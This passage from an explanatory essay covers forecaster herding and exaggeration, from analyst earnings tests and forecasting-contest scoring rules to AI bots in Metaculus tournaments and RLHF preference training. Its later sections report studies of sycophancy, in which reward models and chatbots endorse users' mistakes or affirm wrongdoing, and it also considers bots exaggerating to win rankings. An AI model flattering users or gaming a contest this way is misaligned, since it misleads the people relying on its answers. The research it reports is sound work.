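| Exaggerating | 115 | +15 | +5 | +0.33 | 64% |

The last column assumes a standard deviation of 20 for both the prior and the survey error. It illustrates Chen and Jiang's second test, which counts how often a forecast "overshoots", meaning that it is above both the consensus and the outcome, or below both. Honest forecasts should overshoot half the time. This count is less sensitive than the slope to a few extreme errors.

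Neither test requires the researcher to know what the analyst privately knew. But the tests compare the forecast with the best estimate the analyst could have made from the information, which may differ from the analyst's honest estimate. An overconfident analyst whose honest estimate is 115 would fail even if they reported it truthfully.

### Analysts overshoot, especially upward

Chen and Jiang applied both tests to about 1.37 million quarterly earnings forecasts by 5,306 analysts, covering 3,195 companies between 1985 and 2001. The overall slope was 0.19. By their formula, analysts exaggerated their private information, giving it about 1.23 times the right weight. They note that Zitzewitz had also found excessive weight on private information in 2001 but had not established whether it came from strategy or overconfidence.

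The average hides a large difference between good and bad news:

| Forecasts | Slope | Share that overshot |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.19 | 50.6% |
| Above the consensus | 0.75 | 67.4% |
| Below the consensus | −0.14 | 41.2% |

Analysts with favorable news set their forecasts too far above the consensus, and those with unfavorable news did not set theirs far enough below it. Chen and Jiang call this "optimistic weighting". The first error resembles exaggeration and the second resembles herding, but a wish to please company managers could explain both.

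A simple count can also mislead if all analysts are too optimistic or an unexpected event hits a whole industry. Suppose a sudden recession makes 70% of an industry's forecasts too high, both above and below the consensus. Then 70% of the forecasts above the consensus are too high, and 30% of those below it are too low. The test in *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) deals with this by averaging the two rates, which gives 50%, the same as for honest analysts in an ordinary year.

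The test also remains valid when analysts have similar information, when new information arrives over the forecasting period, and when analysts forecast a slightly different measure of earnings from the one researchers record. Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts "anti-herd", meaning that their forecasts systematically overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information.

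Averaging Chen and Jiang's two rates in the same way gives about 54%, which is more clearly above one half than their overall rate of 50.6%. The overall rate is lower because more forecasts were below the consensus than above it. These figures imply a ratio of nearly two to one.

### Strategy, overconfidence or noise

Chen and Jiang tried to separate strategy from overconfidence with a measure of analysts' ability that exaggeration would not affect. They counted how often an analyst's forecast was on the same side of the consensus as actual earnings. If the consensus is $2.00 and the company earns $2.10, forecasts of $2.05 and $2.30 both count as correct.

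They argued that analysts who become overconfident after a run of successes should exaggerate more the better their track record, but that true ability should make no further difference. Yet among analysts with similar track records, they found that the slope for favorable news was 0.79 higher for an analyst at the 25th percentile of ability than for one at the 75th. Less able analysts seemed to take larger gambles to stand out.

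Other results suggested that incentives mattered. Analysts exaggerated more when they covered heavily traded stocks, where a striking forecast could bring more commissions. They weighted information more optimistically when their employer later underwrote for the company. They misused information less when the earnings announcement was close, perhaps because investors would remember a mistake.

Random noise is harder to rule out. Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, shows that standard tests can give false results when forecasts differ for reasons unrelated to private information, such as a poor statistical model or a mistaken view of long-run growth. Adding noise to the sales example shows how large the problem might be. Surveys show either 120 or 80, so the honest forecasts are 110 and 90, but each forecaster adds or subtracts 5 at random.

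The random part moves the forecast and its error by the same amount. It has a variance of 25, while the honest forecasts have a variance of 100, so the slope is 25/(100 + 25) = 0.2. Chen and Jiang found almost exactly the same slope, yet nobody in the example is trying to look different.

Noise could also explain their result on ability. An analyst who makes more random mistakes would move the consensus in the right direction less often and have a higher slope. It is less clear why noise alone would make analysts more optimistic about companies their employers later underwrite.

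In tests of how forecasters revise, the same noise can look like herding. A forecaster who was too high last month by chance will probably be closer to the others this month, as if the consensus had pulled the forecast back. This may partly explain why the exchange-rate forecasts that Allayioti and Garratt studied appeared to show herding in tests of revisions and anti-herding in tests of errors. Clements applied several tests to US forecasts of inflation and output growth from 1981 to 2013, and concluded that the results did not support herding.

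### How both sets of findings can be true

Hong and colleagues compared inexperienced analysts with experienced ones, while Bernhardt and colleagues compared analysts with an honest forecaster. Inexperienced analysts can therefore stay closer to the consensus than experienced ones do and still exaggerate their differences from it.

For example, private information might deserve a weight of 0.50, while newcomers give it 0.55 and veterans 0.65. If the consensus is 100 and a private survey points to 120, the honest forecast is 110, but newcomers forecast 111 and veterans 113. Newcomers stay closer to the consensus, as Hong and colleagues found, but both groups move too far from it, as Bernhardt and colleagues found. In this case, fear of dismissal would make newcomers' forecasts more honest by bringing them closer to 110.

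Chen and Jiang's results fit this account, since the analysts in their data misused information less when they were early in their careers. Chen and Jiang suggest that early mistakes do more damage because employers and investors have little else to judge a newcomer by. Inexperienced analysts may still herd, but forecasts closer to the consensus are not enough to show that they do.

Herding may also depend on what analysts are asked to produce. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found support for herding in buy and sell recommendations. Stock prices reacted more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer. If investors know that analysts dislike standing apart, they will take a move away from the consensus as a sign of strong information. This evidence is less direct than the earnings tests because it relies on how investors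 interpret recommendations, and a recommendation's error can't be measured against a later figure.

Jegadeesh and Kim found that analysts at larger brokerages herded more in their stock recommendations, whereas Clement and Tse found that analysts at larger brokerages made bolder earnings forecasts. So an analyst's tendency to herd may not carry over from one kind of advice to another.

### Evidence up to 2026

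Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026) made this comparison within the same analysts in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*. They used forecasts for 2007 to 2025 from analysts who predicted both a company's earnings and its capital spending on the same dates. They tested whether an analyst's revision to a forecast predicts the remaining error, defined as the actual result minus the forecast. Analysts revise too little if the slope is positive and too much if it is negative.

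Across 16,687 individual forecasts of each kind, the slope was 0.058 for earnings and −0.072 for capital spending. When an analyst raised an earnings forecast by 10 cents, actual earnings minus the forecast averaged about 0.6 cents more than when the forecast was unchanged. When an analyst raised a capital spending forecast by $10 million, actual spending minus the forecast averaged about $0.7 million less. These biases are small, and revisions explained less than 1% of the variation in errors for either kind of forecast.

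Junior analysts, whom Banerjee and colleagues define as the fifth who had followed a company for the shortest time, revised their forecasts more cautiously than other analysts. This caution increased their bias when forecasting earnings but reduced it when forecasting capital spending, because they overreacted less.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that analysts are more disciplined about earnings than about capital spending because companies report earnings quickly and employers watch earnings forecasts closely. Capital spending is harder to verify and matters less to an analyst's evaluation. In the model, analysts want to be accurate and close to the consensus, but they also enjoy believing that their information is good. Close scrutiny makes this self-deception more harmful to the analyst, so the wish to stay near the consensus dominates in earnings forecasts, while overconfidence dominates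 in forecasts that get less scrutiny.

They argue that a wish to herd or stand out cannot explain the pattern by itself. In a version of the model without self-deception, a wish to stand out can make individual analysts overreact, but the average forecast still underreacts. Yet the average forecast for capital spending overreacted too.

Underreaction to news is consistent with the earlier finding of exaggeration. Suppose everyone expects earnings of 100 until public news justifies a forecast of 120, but the consensus rises only to 115. One analyst also has private information that justifies adding 4, but she adds 6 to the consensus and forecasts 121. Her forecast has risen by 21 when it should have risen by 24, yet it is 6 above the consensus when her private information justified only 4. A test of revisions can therefore show underreaction and a test of distance from the consensus can show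 exaggeration in the same forecast.

*Balancing Act*, by Peyravan, Rountree and Sivaramakrishnan, examined companies that had taken out syndicated loans, where some analysts were affiliated with a lender and probably had better access to private information. After the loan, unaffiliated analysts were more likely to move their forecasts toward those of the affiliated analysts. The unaffiliated analysts' forecasts became more accurate, but the stock market reacted to them less. This looks more like learning from better-informed peers than fear of standing out.

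*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* studied an online platform where users forecast earnings and could look at other users' forecasts first. The data covered 1,317 earnings releases by 471 companies between March 2012 and July 2014. Users who looked gave too little weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate.

For example, if ten people make independent forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the other nine each move halfway toward the first person's forecast, the standard deviation of their individual errors falls to about 7.1. But the first person's error is now part of every forecast, so the standard deviation of the average's error rises to 5.7.

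Analysts also differ in ways that an average can hide. In *A Taxonomy of Analyst Forecasting Behavior*, Weibels compared analysts' price targets with predictions from a machine-learning model. Some analysts stayed close to the model, some herded toward the consensus and others deviated aggressively. Herding increased with career risk and uncertainty about returns, and was associated with lower accuracy.

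### Applying the tests to an AI advisor

The same tests work for any advisor with recorded forecasts and outcomes, including a language model. A researcher needs the model's forecast, the consensus at the time and the eventual result for a large number of questions. The calculation doesn't use any information about the advisor's incentives, such as a career or a reward function, so a positive or negative slope cannot show that a particular training method caused the bias.

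The slope test also works for probabilities. When the market gives a set of events a 60% chance each and the model gives them 70%, the model has used its information well if 70% of them happen. A rate of 75% would suggest herding toward the market, and 65% would suggest exaggeration. The overshoot count does not work for probabilities, because even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 70% is too high in the 30% of cases where the event does not happen.

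Noise is easier to handle with language models, because a researcher can ask a model the same question in two separate runs. If the runs are independent, the random variation in one answer will be unrelated to that in the other. The researcher can then test whether the second answer's distance from the consensus predicts the first answer's error. In the example with random shifts of 5, this would remove the false slope of 0.2. A mistake that the model repeats in every run would remain, however, and could still look like exaggeration.

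## Forecasting contests in which the closest forecast wins

Analysts may overshoot the consensus because coming first is rewarded much more than being fairly accurate. When Ottaviani and Sørensen wrote *The strategy of professional forecasting*, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a forecasting survey twice a year and typically rewarded the most accurate forecaster with a write-up. They suggest that the public remembers who won more easily than how large anyone's errors were. In addition to their model of reputation, they built one in which forecasters compete for a prize of this kind.

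### Why 110 becomes 112.4

In the contest model, a very large number of forecasters each get a private signal, with equal precision and independent errors. They all announce forecasts at the same time, and those closest to the outcome share the prize. With so many forecasters, someone is always almost exactly right, so a forecast wins only if it is also almost exactly right. Its expected payoff is therefore the chance that it is right, divided by the number of other forecasters who are right in that case.

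In the sales example, everyone initially expects 100, and one forecaster's survey shows 120. Her forecast is most likely to be right at 110, her honest estimate, and that chance falls very slowly at first as she raises her forecast. The number of rivals who would share the prize with her falls faster, because they all give some weight to the prior. Their forecasts therefore cluster around 100, and fewer of them are right when sales are far from 100. If the prior and the survey error both have a standard deviation of 20 and her rivals forecast honestly, moving from 110 to 112.4 makes her 1.4% less likely to be right, but she shares the prize with 6.4% fewer people if she is.

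If her rivals report honestly, she should go further still and report 120, the raw survey result. But if everyone did that, forecasts would centre on actual sales, whatever those were. The number of winners would then be the same at every outcome, and 110 would again be her best report. In equilibrium, she reports a number between 110 and 120.

With *t* and *n* again standing for the precision of the signal and of the prior, let *C* be the weight that rivals give their signals. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the payoff from a forecast *c* is

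−½(*t* + *n*)(*c* − honest estimate)² + ½*t*((1 − *C*)/*C*)²(*c* − prior mean)².

The first term is the cost of being less likely to be right, and the second is the gain from having fewer people to share with. In a symmetric equilibrium, the forecaster's best weight is the same *C* that her rivals use. Setting the derivative to zero then gives *nC*² + *tC* − *t* = 0, so

*C* = (√(*t*² + 4*nt*) − *t*) / (2*n*).

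This is always more than the honest weight, *t*/(*t* + *n*). When the survey and the prior are equally precise, the weight is 0.618 instead of 0.5, and the forecast rises from 110 to about 112.4. The incentive is weak by then, since a forecaster who reported 110 against these rivals would earn only about 1% less.

Poorly informed forecasters exaggerate most. If the survey is one ninth as precise as the prior, the honest forecast is 102 and the contest forecast is about 105.6. If it is nine times as precise, the honest forecast is 118 and the contest forecast is 118.2. Forecasters with no private information would all expect sales of 100, but their announced forecasts would be spread as widely as the prior distribution of sales.

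A client who takes the forecast of 112.4 at face value loses little accuracy. The average squared error is 211, compared with 200 for honest forecasts and 273 for the coarse forecasts of the reputational equilibrium. If the client knows the equilibrium weight, they can work out from 112.4 that the survey showed 120, so they lose no accuracy.

Exaggeration can improve a simple average of many forecasts. Each honest forecast gives half its weight to the prior, so if sales turn out to be 140, a large group of honest forecasters would average only 120, while contest forecasts would average about 125. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, cite a 2013 result of this kind by Lichtendahl and co-authors, but note that better ways of combining forecasts usually beat a simple average and can use honest reports.

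The slope test used on analysts would give 0.19 for the equal-precision example, the same as Chen and Jiang's overall figure. The match is partly luck, since the example's result depends on the assumed precision.

### A rival whose forecast is visible

The result also depends on everyone announcing at once. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention 1980 work by Steele and Zidek on two forecasters who announce one after the other, which gives the second a clear advantage. Suppose the first says 105, and the second expects sales of 112, with a standard deviation of 14. If she reports 112, she wins when sales are above 108.5, a chance of 60%. If she reports just over 105, she wins when sales are above 105, a chance of 69%, so a prize for the closest forecast makes her herd toward her rival.

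### When reputation and rank pull in opposite directions

Forecasters may want both to win and to look well informed. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives in a weighted geometric average of the reputational and contest payoffs. The ratio of the weights, θ, measures how much reputation matters relative to winning. In the sales example, detailed forecasts break down when θ reaches a critical level. Below it, their formula gives these forecasts after a survey result of 120:

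| θ as a share of the critical level | Weight on the survey | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only winning matters) | 0.62 | 112.4 |
| ¼ | 0.50 | 110 |
| ½ | 0.37 | 107.3 |
| ¾ | 0.21 | 104.1 |

Forecasters are honest only at one exact value of θ, which Marinovic and colleagues call a "knife-edge" case. That value depends on the precision of the signal and the prior, so a mix of motives that makes forecasts of one quantity honest would generally distort forecasts of another.

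Forecasters in the contest still herd even though the client expects it. In the purely reputational model, shading had no downside for the forecaster, so no amount of it was stable. In the contest, shading has a downside because the prize depends on the announced number itself. Once θ reaches the critical level, the prize is too weak to limit shading, and only coarse forecasts can be informative.

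Marinovic and colleagues fitted the model to 1,318 forecasts of annual US growth that *Business Week* published for 1972 to 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, whereas honest forecasting would have given it 0.13. The pure contest formula gives 0.32 with the same estimates of precision. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that forecasters cared only about the contest.

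Overconfident forecasters would produce the same pattern, and Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters who start from different priors could inflate the estimate. The contest explanation also fits poorly with their comparison to the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters, where forecasts were even more dispersed than in the survey with names. One possible reason is that forecasters often seem to send the anonymous survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication.

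### Probability forecasts

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting maximizes a forecaster's expected score, but not her chance of getting the highest score in the field. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both. They found that a competitive forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than her true belief. As a result, well-calibrated forecasters can look overconfident, although a decision maker who understands their motives can correct for the exaggeration.

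Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. Ann's rival reports 90%. Ann has already taken the rival's opinion into account and believes the event has an 80% chance. If she reports 80%, she gets the better score only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90%, she gets the better score if the event happens.

| Ann's report | Chance of the better score | Expected lead in Brier score |
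|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | +0.010 |
| 95% | 80% | −0.013 |
| 100% | 80% | −0.030 |

Ann's report of 95% is both more extreme than her belief and closer to her rival's 90%. If the rival's forecast is the consensus, Ann is herding by the usual definition. So testing whether forecasts are too extreme is different from testing whether they are too far from the crowd.

If a judge pays Ann in proportion to her lead, instead of giving a prize to whoever is ahead, her best report is 80%, as the last column shows. Kilgour and Gerchak used this principle in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), basing each forecaster's payment on her own score minus the average score of the others. Metaculus's Peer score has the same form. But if an organizer ranks forecasters by these differences and pays only the top one, an honest report is no longer the best one.

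Contests with few questions distort forecasts the most, as Sempere and a co-author warned in a forum post about forecasting tournaments. Suppose 100 bots forecast ten independent events, each with a true 80% chance of happening. Ninety-nine bots report 80% for every event, and one reports 99%. The bold bot has a much worse expected logarithmic score, but it comes first if all ten events happen, which is an 11% chance. Each of the other bots has about a 0.9% chance of coming first. With 100 questions, the bold bot would win less than once in 10,000 contests.

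Besides exaggerating, forecasters can try to improve their rank by anticipating their competitors' entries. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Landgraf modelled both the games and the entries competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

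### A lottery that restores honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner, no contest with a single prize can make honest reporting strictly better than any other report in every case. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some changes to a report don't affect who wins. In the table, for example, Ann has the same chance of winning whether she reports 70% or 80%.

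Their solution is to let accuracy determine each entrant's chance in a lottery. For one event and *N* forecasters, with a proper score that runs from 0 to 1, a forecaster wins the prize with probability

1/*N* + (1/*N*) × (own score − average score of the others).

These probabilities add up to one. Because there is only one prize, a forecaster wants to maximize her chance of winning it, which means maximizing her expected score. If the score is one minus the Brier score, Ann's chance is 50.5% when she reports 80% and 49.4% when she reports 95%. Dividing each score by the total would also give probabilities that add up to one, but the total depends on the outcome, so this would distort reports in the same way as a skill score.

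With several events, the organizer can pick one at random and run the lottery on it. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, even if the events are related. But the best forecaster often loses. In a field of *N* forecasters, her chance of winning is at most 2/*N*, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 would win at most 2% of the time. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest that keeps forecasters honest picks the more accurate one more often.

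They propose a second version that runs a separate lottery for every event and gives the prize to the forecaster who wins the most lotteries. The probability that it picks the best forecaster approaches one as the number of independent events grows. Forecasters remain honest if they think they can't learn anything about the other events from one event's outcome or from other people's forecasts of that event.

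But the second version may need many events. If one of two forecasters has an average lead of 0.05, she has a 52.5% chance of winning each lottery and about an 81% chance of being ahead after 300 events. In a field of 100, the same lead over the average rival gives her a 1.05% chance of winning each lottery, compared with about 1% for an average entrant. After 300 events, she would be only slightly more likely than the others to win the prize.

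Both versions also require a score with upper and lower limits. This excludes the unmodified logarithmic score, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens loses infinitely many points.

### Tournaments with AI entrants

Metaculus does not use such a lottery. Under its rules in 2026, a forecaster's rank in a tournament depends on the sum of her Peer scores, with zero for any question she skips. Her share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Metaculus describes this as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

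Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* illustrates the rule with five forecasters, 30 questions and a prize pool of $1,000. The best forecaster averages +40 per question and ends with 1,200 points. An equally good forecaster who joins halfway through gets 600, one who averages +10 gets 300, and the other two finish below zero. Dividing the pool in proportion to the squared scores gives the first three $762, $190 and $48. Metaculus no longer pays prizes below $50, so the third would now get nothing.

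Metaculus squares forecasters' total scores to concentrate the prize money at the top. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that paying in proportion to the unsquared total spread the money too thinly. Under the squared rule, the winner of a past tournament would have received 21% of the pool on average, and the top ten 73%.

Squaring also rewards risk, because the expected square of a total is the square of its expected value plus its variance. The effect is larger when there are fewer questions or the entrant is less skilled. Metaculus (2026) reports that GreeneiBot2, the winner of its spring bot tournament, averaged 18.9 points per question, with a confidence interval that implies a standard deviation of about 32. Over 300 independent questions, the variance would add only 1% to the square of that bot's expected total. Over 50 questions, it would add 6%. A bot that averaged 3 points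 with the same spread would have much more to gain from gambling, because the variance would add 38% even over 300 questions.

The main bot tournaments are long enough to limit this problem. The spring tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, and bot makers from outside Metaculus competed for $50,000. Metaculus (2026) announced the same prize money for the summer tournament, with 300 to 500 questions. It also announced MiniBench, a series of two-week contests, each with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. Under the spring rules in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, no human could intervene in a bot's forecasts. Each user could also enter only one bot for prizes, which stops a developer from entering several bots that gamble in opposite directions.

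Metaculus ranks bots by their total rather than their average score, partly because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. In spring, a bot called futuresearch had an average that would have put it in the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and came 41st.

Rank may matter more in the Metaculus Cup, where bots compete with people. Bots cannot win its prize money, but a high ranking is good publicity for a forecasting company. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, each season has about fifty questions and luck plays a large part. In August 2026, de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup.

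A tournament prize will lead a language model to exaggerate only if its developer tells it about the prize, adjusts its forecasts afterwards as Landgraf did, or selects for boldness, perhaps unintentionally. A developer who tries several versions in short contests and keeps the winner will tend to keep one that made bold forecasts and got lucky. Training methods that run small tournaments among a model's own answers could select for boldness in a similar way.

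There seems to be no published evidence that AI entrants exaggerate to win. Metaculus's spring analysis compares the accuracy of bots and professional forecasters but does not test for this. The known details of the bots' design are weak evidence that they don't exaggerate. Metaculus' *FutureEval* notes that most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots does not mention rank or prizes, and it includes the statement that good forecasters put "extra weight on the status quo outcome".

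Heavy exaggeration would also have made the bots less accurate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. But combining forecasts can hide exaggeration by individual bots, and bots that exaggerated and lost would not have made the team.

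## Chatbots compared side by side or held to a reference model

A person choosing between two chatbots' answers often has only their own knowledge to go on, whereas the organizer of a forecasting contest can wait for the outcome before naming a winner. Developers use such choices to train models and to decide which one to release.

### From choices to a reward

Preference training begins with raters, who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number, and the usual formula, known as Bradley–Terry, converts the gap between two numbers into a probability:

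chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot on this reward, usually with a penalty for departing from a reference model.

Raters compare answers only in the first step. The reward model then scores each answer by itself, so any pull toward the consensus must come from the raters' preferences, errors in the reward model, or the reference model.

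### A judge who must pick one of two speakers

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study how two speakers behave when each wants only to be picked by a judge. One is an expert who knows the answer, and the other is a "quack" who knows nothing about it. The judge wants to pick the expert but has only a noisy signal of her own. In the main application, the speakers are two chatbots, one of which has access to the data or tool that the question requires.

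To adapt the sales example to this model, suppose sales are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, so the average is still 100. The judge has a hunch that is off by at most 50 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If her hunch is 140, she knows sales are between 90 and 190. The informed chatbot says 170, which is the truth. If the other chatbot says 60, she knows it is bluffing. If it says 120, both answers are plausible.

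In the best equilibrium for the judge, the informed chatbot always tells the truth, and the uninformed one picks a number at random from the same distribution as the true answers. Two plausible answers are then equally likely to be true, so the judge loses nothing by picking either. She favors the one further from 100. Under one version of the rule that Hörner and Onuchic derive, she would pick 170 over 120 72% of the time.

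Extreme answers need this advantage because they are less often plausible. An answer of 200 is plausible only if the judge's hunch is at least 150, while an answer of 100 is plausible for any hunch between 50 and 150. The table shows how the uninformed chatbot fares with each answer:

| Uninformed chatbot's answer | Chance that it is plausible | Chance of being picked if the judge tosses a coin between plausible answers | Chance of being picked if the judge favors extremes |
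|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 25% | 21% |
| 150 | 44% | 22% | 21% |
| 200 | 25% | 13% | 21% |

The last column is constant because the judge favors extreme answers just enough to offset their disadvantage. The uninformed chatbot then does equally well with any answer, so it can spread its answers out.

If the judge breaks ties evenly, the uninformed chatbot does best by always saying 100. The informed one still tells the truth, because only a true answer is sure to be plausible. The judge picks the informed chatbot 75% of the time, compared with 79% when she favors extremes. The arrangement is also unstable, because the informed chatbot almost never says exactly 100. A judge who noticed this would stop breaking ties evenly and reject any answer of 100.

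In Ottaviani and Sørensen's reputational models, advisors pander to the judge's prior. An advisor's payoff in these models is the judge's opinion of her ability, so two advisors who seem equally credible must earn the same. A judge who has to choose between two such advisors can treat them differently, and even this tie-breaking recreates the pandering.

An uninformed advisor's honest estimate is 100, so by the definitions used here the invented answers are exaggeration, and the answer that Hörner and Onuchic call pandering is honest. Yet the judge in this example is better off with the invented answers, because she can rule out many of them. If she relies on the answer she picks, her average squared error is about 292, compared with 417 when the uninformed chatbot always says 100 and she chooses by coin toss.

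Hörner and Onuchic also prove that no other procedure would identify the expert more often, not even a structured debate or a selection rule that the judge commits to in advance. The judge can do worse if the speakers answer in turn, so that the second hears the first. In the sales example, if her hunch is always off by less than 25, she does worse this way in every truthful equilibrium than she would with simultaneous answers.

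### When the uninformed chatbot plays safe

The even spread of invented answers depends on assuming that every true answer is equally likely. If true answers cluster tightly enough around the middle, the uninformed chatbot stops giving extreme answers. Within the range it still uses, its answers have the same spread as the true answers.

A good reputation has a similar effect. Suppose the judge starts out 60% confident that chatbot A is the informed one. By Hörner and Onuchic's formula, an uninformed A answers only between about 33 and 167, while an uninformed B still uses the whole range from 0 to 200. The judge favors A whenever its answer is plausible, so A gains by giving answers that are more likely to be plausible. Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing this by changing what users know about a chatbot's identity and checking whether its errors move toward what users already believed.

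The judge's hunch may also make some answers seem unlikely without ruling any out. In that case, the uninformed chatbot sometimes gives each possible answer, but it gives moderate ones more often than the truth is moderate. The judge still leans toward extremes on the whole, but picks the more moderate answer when her hunch is near the middle.

The better-informed speaker still tells the truth under all these changes. The same is true if both speakers are imperfectly informed, provided that the less-informed one has only a garbled version of what the other knows. The proof fails if they have independent evidence, as two chatbots might if they searched different sources.

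Applying the result to training also requires raters who behave like the judge. When two answers seem equally credible, raters would have to give the less expected one a higher reward, by the right amount.

### What real raters prefer

The available evidence suggests that raters do the opposite. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer more typical text. They measured typicality as the probability that a language model gives the text before any preference training. They used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating.

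The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, roughly from 41% to 59%, as it went from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to one standard deviation more typical. The result was similar when typicality was measured with either of two language models, and across all 28,283 pairs after adjusting for correctness.

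*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a simpler check on four other datasets, one of which GPT-4 had labeled. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. This check is weaker because it did not hold correctness constant, and a good language model may also give correct answers a higher probability.

Even the matched pairs don't prove that raters dislike unusual conclusions. Typical text may be clearer, which would be a good reason to rate it more helpful. The measure also covers every word of an answer, so an unusual claim in ordinary prose could count as typical. Still, the raters showed no sign of the preference for less expected answers that Hörner and Onuchic's judge needs.

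*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when unsure raters have to give a rating, it may carry no information about what they value, and recommends letting them say that they cannot judge. If such ratings were random, they would break ties evenly, which leads an uninformed chatbot to give the safe answer.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts early evidence that raters also like answers that agree with the user. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found that people in a dataset from Anthropic were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

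Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. The prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward.

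To test whether this gap predicts behavior, they sampled several answers from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answer endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less often on the other prompts.

Even when a majority of raters prefer agreement, the resulting reward may not favor it on average. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth, unusually good correction 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. Yet under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average reward of the corrections is higher by about 0.1, because the large reward gap in favor of the tenth correction outweighs the nine small gaps in favor of agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the formula fits the raters' choices, the average of these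 gaps determines whether light training increases agreement.

They also calculate the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect such answers during training, and they did not test the change.

A chatbot that panders to whoever judges its answer is herding only if that judge shares the consensus view. Agreeing with the user can lead it away from the consensus. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

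Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. Some imagined themselves in such a dispute and read one reply, while 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved of their actions. In the comparisons between chatbots, they were also 13% more inclined to return to a sycophantic one. Participants did not compare replies side by side, and they had a real or imagined personal stake that a hired rater may lack. The results therefore apply most directly to training on users' own ratings. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

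Reward models and language models used as judges also show preferences that have little to do with consensus. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested both and found an 89.5% preference for structured answers and a 60.1% preference for verbose ones. A chatbot trained on these preferences could converge on one format while its conclusions remained as varied as before.

### The pull of the reference model

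Even with a perfect reward, the penalty can keep a chatbot close to the reference model's usual answers. Developers use it because reward models make mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, without a penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit those mistakes.

The standard penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. To compute this divergence, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the trained model makes an answer than the reference model does, and average it over the trained model's answers. For a given prompt, the policy that maximizes average reward minus the penalty is

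π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where π_ref(*y*) is the reference model's probability for answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot bring a gain. This requires *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) to be the same for every answer, and solving for π(*y*) gives the formula.

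Suppose that the reference model gives a common wrong answer 99% of the time and a rare correct one 1% of the time. A checker pays 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. The formula multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e^(1/β):

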